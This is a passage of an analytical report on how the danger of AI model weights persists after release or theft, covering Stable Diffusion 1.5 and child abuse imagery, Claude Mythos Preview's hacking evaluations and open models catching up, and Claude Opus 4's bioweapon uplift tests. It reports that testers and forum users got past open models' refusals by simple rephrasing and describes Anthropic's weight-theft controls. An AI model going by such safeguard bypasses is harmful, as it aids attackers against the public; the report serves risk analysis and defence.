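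People kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 anyway. ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion Models Family* describes it as still common, along with users' fine-tuned versions and ControlNet, an add-on that lets artists control an image's layout. As with LLaMA, users improved the model for years after its developers had stopped.

### Abuse imagery and older open models

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images indexed in LAION's large public database of links to online pictures and their captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the database contained links to sexual images of children. LAION withdrew it at once and in August 2024 published a version with more than 2,000 links removed. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researchers had also called an older, lightly filtered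 version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", a phrase that covers all sexual images, most of which may not have involved children. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" themselves.

Cleaning the database did not change models that developers had already trained. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to remove knowledge from a trained model, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Their claim covers open image models as a group, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of Stable Diffusion 1.5's share.

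The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, publishes the best counts. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. This was 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The 2026 figures so far cover only still images. Analysts assessed 6,310 in the first six months, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

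Some of the images depict real people. Analysts recognise survivors whose abuse happened years ago and report that offenders now produce new images of them. The harm to these survivors continues even though better image models exist.

Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 still images in 2025, compared with around 7,000 in 2024 if the foundation counted the same categories in both years. That would be a fall of about a third, followed by a sharp rise in 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page explains that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and on what the public reports. Offenders also share material on private networks that analysts can't see, so the true totals are probably higher. The counts show that abuse with open models is continuing and probably growing, but they don't separate images made with Stable Diffusion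 1.5, a model from 2022, from images made with newer models.

### What Runway's removal changed

On 29 August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News, and did not mention abuse.

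Runway may have had other reasons for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the one it gave was commercial. The file was earning the company nothing, and it no longer wanted to maintain it. The timing of the removal followed Runway's costs more closely than the model's danger.

Another Hugging Face account had a mirror of the model in place by 7 September, nine days after the original was deleted. The site shows a number beside each model, presumably its downloads over the previous month. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.98 million for the mirror in January 2025 and 3.77 million by April. In November 2025, more than a year after the deletion and three years after the model's release, the number was still 2.36 million.

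Most of these downloads are surely harmless. Artists and researchers use the model, and software often fetches models automatically, so one user can account for many downloads. Without a comparable figure from just before the deletion, it is impossible to tell whether Runway reduced use at all, but the downloads do show that the model remained easy to find. In Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* notes, another user who uploaded an archive copy described the model as several major upgrades behind and worth preserving for testing old models.

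When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A host's ban can make a file harder to find, which probably deters some casual users, but it doesn't remove the copies on people's own machines. Casper and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4o, a closed model whose faulty 2025 update OpenAI could reverse because it controlled every copy in use.

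Governments can act against people who hold a model file even when nobody can recall it. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a model, with sentences of up to five years for developing one. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation noted that no American federal law explicitly bans such generators, though prosecutors can charge people who make the images. In the expression for added danger, such laws count as improved defences, R(t). They may reduce harm from a model already in circulation, but police have to find offenders one at a time.

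### Why misusers keep an old model, and when they leave it

Offenders who want no record of their activity will accept a worse model to avoid a company's servers. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse imagery, because these models run locally and without moderation. Members of some offender forums warn one another against cloud services because companies could trace what they do.

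Safeguards can also make newer open models less attractive. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released a month after version 1.5, and many users stayed with the older model. A successor can therefore be less useful for misuse even if it is better for almost everyone else. This means F(t) for one kind of harm can stay flat for a while even as free models improve in general. It probably won't stay flat for long, because Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any open model.

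Users also stay with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because add-ons written for it generally don't work with later versions, so switching means giving up a collection that other people built over years. Customers who were slow to leave Claude 3 Opus faced a similar problem with their own software. The old model also runs on cheaper equipment because its main network has about 860 million weights, compared with 2.6 billion for Stable Diffusion XL. Someone who only needs a picture convincing enough to harass or deceive gains little from better image quality.

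A stolen closed model would have only some of these attractions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed useful partly because a large and mostly law-abiding community kept writing software for it. A state that stole a frontier model and kept it secret would have to do that work alone. If an activist published the same model, a community could form around it, as one did around LLaMA, and it could stay useful much longer. The danger of a theft may therefore depend on both what the model can do and whether the thief shares it.

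Offenders still misuse Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its absolute hazard is real, but its marginal hazard may now be close to zero. If every copy disappeared tomorrow, most offenders could move to another free model, and the harm would probably fall only a little.

Offenders switch to a new free model when it can do something the old one can't. The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 came in a year when, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, far more open video models became available. Its figures had shown no comparable jump when still images became sharper. People who sell unrestricted chatbots to criminals follow a similar pattern. WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext described in July 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, although LLaMA had been circulating for four months. By 2025 Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, had found products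 under the same name that used newer models: Mixtral, an open model that Mistral released in December 2023, and Grok, a closed model that one seller accessed through xAI's ordinary paid service.

That seller was willing to risk being monitored, presumably because he could replace a blocked account and his product had to compete with others. People who trade in abuse imagery are more cautious and have more reason to keep a model file they can run in private.

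## Claude Mythos Preview: cyber capability against defences that improve

Claude Mythos Preview would have been especially dangerous if outsiders had got its weights, unlike LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights outsiders did get. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, gave access only to organisations that defend important software, and replaced it two months later. No theft of its weights has come to light. Outside testers measured its hacking ability, and a free model of roughly similar ability appeared less than five months later. These dates can be used to estimate what a stolen copy would have been worth and how long it would have stayed dangerous.

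### A model for defenders

Most programs contain mistakes, and those that let an attacker break in are called vulnerabilities. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that fixes one. Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the restricted release, that Mythos Preview could outdo almost all human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Developers have patched all of these flaws.

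Anthropic did not offer the model to the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses. Instead it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

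An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. It does not say how many they had fixed. The figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself, are more detailed:

| Serious flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
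| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly. Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of the reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But many are overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

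Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June, the day it launched Claude Mythos 5, meaning the model still worked but the company no longer recommended it. In early December, Anthropic had still not set a retirement date for the model.

### The 32-step attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly with simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold in the network must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

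A month later, a newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Each checkpoint had only ten attempts, so the increase from 3 to 6 could be chance. However, the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

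If the improvement was real, someone who stole the April file would not have it, although they might have made some of the same gains by fine-tuning the model themselves.

The simulation was also easier to attack than a real company's network would be. No human defenders watched the network, nothing happened when the model set off an alert, and AISI had built in a route that led to the goal. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network without help, but not that it could have broken into a bank.

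### What patches do to a stolen model

A copy of Mythos Preview would be as good at finding flaws in December 2026 as it was in April, but some of the flaws it could find would be gone, partly because defenders ran the same model on the same code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A thief with the stolen copy would search Firefox in much the same way, so he would often find flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. He would probably still find others, because a model explores differently on each run.

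Defenders also move on to newer models, which should find most of the flaws an old model finds, and others it misses. And some defences don't depend on finding flaws. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no built-in route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after Mythos Preview, failed in every attempt, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run.

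AISI did not publish a result for Mythos Preview on this network, but a later model failed there, which suggests that ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly, might have stopped Mythos Preview too. This is tentative because an attacker could run a stolen model for longer or guide it by hand. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI expects better tools, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results.

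A simple calculation shows why a stolen model's danger can fall a long way without reaching zero. Let S be the number of flaws that the model could find and use. Each year defenders remove a share p of them, and programmers write new software that adds n more. Then

S(next year) = S(this year) × (1 − p) + n

and S eventually settles at n/p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S starts at 1,000, defenders remove half of the flaws each year and new software adds 100. S falls to 600, then 400, then 300, and levels off at 200. If developers check new code with a better model before they publish it, n might drop to 20 and S would settle at 40.

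In the expression for added danger, a fall in S raises R(t), the share of harm that improved defences prevent, but danger doesn't fall in proportion to S. An attacker may need only one usable flaw in the target system, so a hospital with two flaws may be hardly safer than one with twenty.

The calculation also treats a flaw as gone once defenders remove it, but that happens at different times on different machines because each user has to install the developer's patch. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take scarce expertise. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview worked on its own to build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and, without seeing the source code, 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows patches. Publishing a patch therefore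 somewhat increases the risk to people who don't install it quickly.

### EternalBlue and the life of a single exploit

EternalBlue is the closest precedent for a stolen hacking tool. The US National Security Agency wrote this exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files between computers, and reportedly used it for years. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

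The worst damage came after the patch, to victims who still had unpatched machines. On 12 May WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. On 27 June NotPetya used EternalBlue along with other methods and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. In August 2018, 17 months after the patch, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

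Exploits that stay secret can last much longer. In a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it survived 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of the flaws in a stockpile.

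That last figure probably no longer holds, because it comes from a time when a few skilled people searched for flaws by hand and rarely found the same ones. If thousands of defenders run similar models on the same code, they should find an attacker's secret flaw much more often, and the average exploit should stop working sooner. The study also covered only one group's collection, which may not resemble a government's.

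Patching does less to protect against a stolen model than against a stolen exploit. EternalBlue attacks one flaw, so it is useless against patched machines. If a developer patches a flaw that a stolen copy of Mythos Preview found, the thief can have the model look for another, including in programs written after the theft, though the patch makes that search harder.

The EternalBlue exploit had some advantages over a stolen model, though. It was ready to use and cost almost nothing to run. A model needs expensive chips, hours or days of work, and someone who can choose targets and judge its results. Criminals across the world copied EternalBlue within weeks, whereas a thief who kept a stolen model to himself would be a single attacker with limited computing power.

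### How far free models trail in hacking

Open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones in general ability in four to eight months. AISI studied hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The open models were GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

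The main test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

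AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks, where the gap was wider. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking when it was new. AISI combined the results into a catch-up lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

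The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got around V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Some caveats apply to the 4-to-7-month figure:

- AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.
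- The network results rest on few simulations, and they don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.
- The study could only match GLM-5.2 with models from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI said its result couldn't predict how soon open models would repeat them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), AISI's counterpart, independently reached a similar result, rating GLM-5.2's hacking ability as equal to Opus 4.6's.

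Tests later in July suggested that the April jump would be hard to match. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code.

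| Model | Average progress on "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run any code (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | 76% | 20 |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, so some of Mythos Preview's ability had become freely available, though Kimi K3 was much less reliable. The overall estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone, and the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where Kimi K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set of challenges.

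In general ability, Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by only a little over four months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, or training on another model's answers, as one explanation for the larger gap in hacking. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about exploits. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of the abilities they cover. The explanation is a guess, since Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking.

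### GLM-5.3 and the end of the lead

The gap closed faster than the July results suggested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai said it would use the time to strengthen the safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 harder tasks in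 an Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and the result supports its case that powerful open models need stronger safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models, but puts it where the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the comparison is with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two findings may differ because Epoch AI's index averages many hacking skills and ExploitBench tests one. So GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by the end of August, but may still have trailed it at other parts of an attack.

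If a free model matched Mythos Preview at the end of August, the catch-up lag was a little under five months. By the rule used for GPT-5, a thief who took the file on the day Mythos Preview was announced would have gained that much time over everyone who waited for the free model. A theft on 9 June, when Anthropic had already replaced Mythos Preview, would still have gained about eleven weeks. Mythos Preview was an outdated product during those weeks, but a stolen copy would have been the best hacking model that anyone could run without supervision.

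Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview probably made its weights more valuable to a criminal. Anyone could subscribe to GPT-5, but people outside the programme could not openly buy access to Mythos Preview at any price. Banerjee's doubts about reselling stolen weights apply less to a model like this, because they assumed that free models were only a couple of months behind. A criminal could more cheaply have stolen a login from one of the roughly 200 organisations with access, though Anthropic could have cut that login off.

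### What happened once everyone had such a model

GLM-5.3's release gives an idea of what might have happened if Mythos Preview had been stolen and published. Criminals quickly took an interest in free models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by 25 June, nine days after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its refusals.

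In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox from its security fixes, whose code Mozilla publishes before the update reaches users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, this worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and took 12 to 48 hours each time. The model used an unpublished flaw to get out of the protected area in which browsers run web pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers had reported it.

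Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help in the spring, but an open model could still break into Firefox in the autumn. A similar attack on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000. Early access to Mythos Preview doesn't explain the difference, because the makers of both browsers had used it. Epoch AI warns that a better model might break Chrome too.

Commentators disagree about whether all this amounts to a disaster. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that this prediction seemed wrong. He argued that an open Mythos Preview in April would have caused more attacks, but that the world would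 have been "more or less fine".

A run of critical vulnerabilities then appeared in widely used software, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. He also points out that an exploit is one step of an attack. An attacker using the Firefox method, for example, still has to get victims to visit a web page.

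However, GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an April leak would have done. By the end of August, defenders had spent nearly five months fixing flaws, many with Mythos Preview. Software did not have those fixes in April. The calm in September might mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked.

The bad news from October is just as hard to interpret. A surge in published vulnerabilities can be a good sign if it means defenders are finding more of them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not identify the models the attackers used.

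### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in models that anyone can run the "adaptation buffer". She doesn't think governments can keep a given ability out of the wrong hands forever, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. A model that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. A government trying to stop this would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective over time.

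She instead proposes using the delay to prepare. While only a few companies have the ability, everyone else knows what attackers will soon be able to do. For hacking, preparing could mean helping power companies and hospitals rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She thinks postponing the release of open equivalents and forecasting dangerous abilities before they arrive could lengthen this period. She calls her recommendations a sketch, as she is not a cybersecurity expert.

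Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restrictions become less practical as more companies build advanced AI, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. They conclude that society should also try to reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. In the expression for added danger, restrictions slow the growth of F(t), which is what free models can do, and adaptation raises R(t).

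Project Glasswing is close to a trial of this idea, and it shows why the buffer depends on containment. The buffer protects the public only while attackers don't have the model. If a state had secretly stolen Mythos Preview in April, the buffer against that state would have ended that day, while defenders went on planning as if they had months. Containment also helps only for a limited time. Once GLM-5.3 was out, an attacker who wanted to build exploits had little reason to steal Mythos Preview.

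The buffer may be too short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one took less than three. A maintainer who received a report on 22 May, with the usual 90 days to act on it, had until 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Users still had to install the patch, and some never do, as EternalBlue showed. Z.ai's two-week delay helped even less, since serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch after their maintainers heard about them.

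Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. She also says a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Another worry is that defenders waste the time they get. In open-source software, 530 reported flaws had received only 75 patches, and about 4,450 suspected flaws were still unchecked. Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. The main obstacle in open-source software seems to have been a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and a longer buffer helps with that only if someone pays for the work.

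Much of the necessary work has little to do with AI. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, cut unnecessary connections to the internet, and take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he admitted none of this advice was new. Many organisations had ignored it for years, and it is unclear whether five more months would persuade them to follow it.

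Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings confidential but later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Publication helps other defenders look for the same mistakes, but it can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed for patches.

Each new model also starts another buffer before defenders have finished using the last one. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardened Zero Energy network in a median of about 15 hours, for $168 of computing. The test had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so it doesn't show that well-run companies are helpless. But the result gives thieves much more reason to steal Astra than Mythos Preview, and defenders have to prepare for Astra's abilities while they are still patching flaws that Mythos Preview found.

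The buffer helps against hacking because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. Toner's examples of defences against biological threats, such as stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines, would take years.

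## Claude Opus 4: biological capability in a retired model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and retired it from its own platforms on 15 June 2026. It now directs the model's former users to Opus 4.8. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its stronger protections against theft, because the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has kept the weights.

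No software update can protect a population against a biological attack, so Opus 4 is a better example than GPT-5 or Mythos Preview of a model whose danger might outlast its market value. It is harder to establish how dangerous Opus 4 was, because it helped people a great deal in a paper-based test, but a laboratory trial that included it found little benefit.

### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself and has since changed. ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released its earlier models under ASL-2, whose security measures defended against opportunistic thieves, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

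One part of ASL-3 limits what customers can get from a model, and the other protects the model's weights from theft. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why a model needs both parts. Specialists had advised the company that a model would help with a weapon mainly by answering questions over a long period, rather than by supplying a single fact. Classifiers can interrupt that on Anthropic's servers, but a thief could run the model without them.

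The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". That covered activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as states that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out two groups:

- States that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups that have similar resources. Anthropic did not claim that it could stop them. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.
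- Employees who have access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can request it.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Company devices block programs that aren't on an approved list. When Opus 4 came out, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

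The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's file were one terabyte and an attacker could send out one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, copying the file would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus 4 or the transfer limits it uses, and in 2025 it described this control as preliminary.

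After Opus 4's retirement, its classifiers have no more requests to check, so only the security measures still matter. Amazon and Google may have kept running the model on their servers after June 2026, in which case the classifiers would still matter there. ASL-3 required such partners to protect the model with equivalent controls.

### The planning trial

Anthropic based its decision on a series of tests, nearly all of them about biology. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied instead on analysis by the British and American governments. Opus 4's system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, describes the results.

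The most direct test of uplift gave people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten participants, whom Anthropic hired through two outside companies. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The average scores were:

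- 25% (± 13 points) with the internet only
- 42% (± 11 points) with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model
- 63% (± 13 points) with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reports an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, calculated by dividing the Opus 4 score by the internet-only score. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and, in an earlier round, 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic had concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a raw increase of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3, and activated the protections as a precaution.

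That caution seems right for such a small trial. If both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The upper line also looks impossible to reach. If the ratio simply compares average scores, and the control group averages 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using the model would give a ratio of only 4 and a raw increase of 0.75, missing both marks. So the trial could provide some reassurance about a model but could hardly have shown that one was dangerous.

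Every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, also contained critical failures, so the plans might have been useless in practice. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the Claude 4 groups made substantially fewer such errors than the control group.

The other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. On two long computer-based virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score above 80% as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 and one below 50% as a sign that it didn't. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's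 threshold of 27.

Simple knowledge tests had become less useful by then. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored human experts on a hard virology quiz, so Anthropic could learn little from a higher score for Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* also found that models quickly outscored experts and approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge.

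It is also unclear whether Opus 4 was unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. OpenAI's o3 was already ahead of Opus 4 in general ability and may have been just as helpful to a novice. Opus 4 may have been the first model that needed ASL-3, or only the first to be tested this way.

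### Why a stolen copy would keep this ability

Mythos Preview loses some of its value to a thief whenever a company fixes a software flaw that the model could have found. Biology has few equivalent fixes. The research that Opus 4 learned from stays published, and a laboratory method that worked in 2025 will probably still work in 2035. The human body won't change much in that time either, and a population can become more vulnerable as protection from old vaccinations wears off.

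Suppose that defenders remove half of the remaining weaknesses in software each year but only 3% of those in public health, and that no new ones appear. A weakness in public health here means, loosely, any way in which a population lacks protection. After five years, about 3% of the original weaknesses would remain in software and about 86% in public health. These rates are invented, but the gap would be large for any plausible pair of rates.

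This argument covers only whether the danger fades. How large the danger is to begin with depends on how much Opus 4 can help someone do the physical work, which the planning trial did not test. Someone with a plan would also still need materials, equipment and patience.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether a step has gone well. If these skills are the main obstacle, a model that answers questions may not help a novice much. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the company suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believed.

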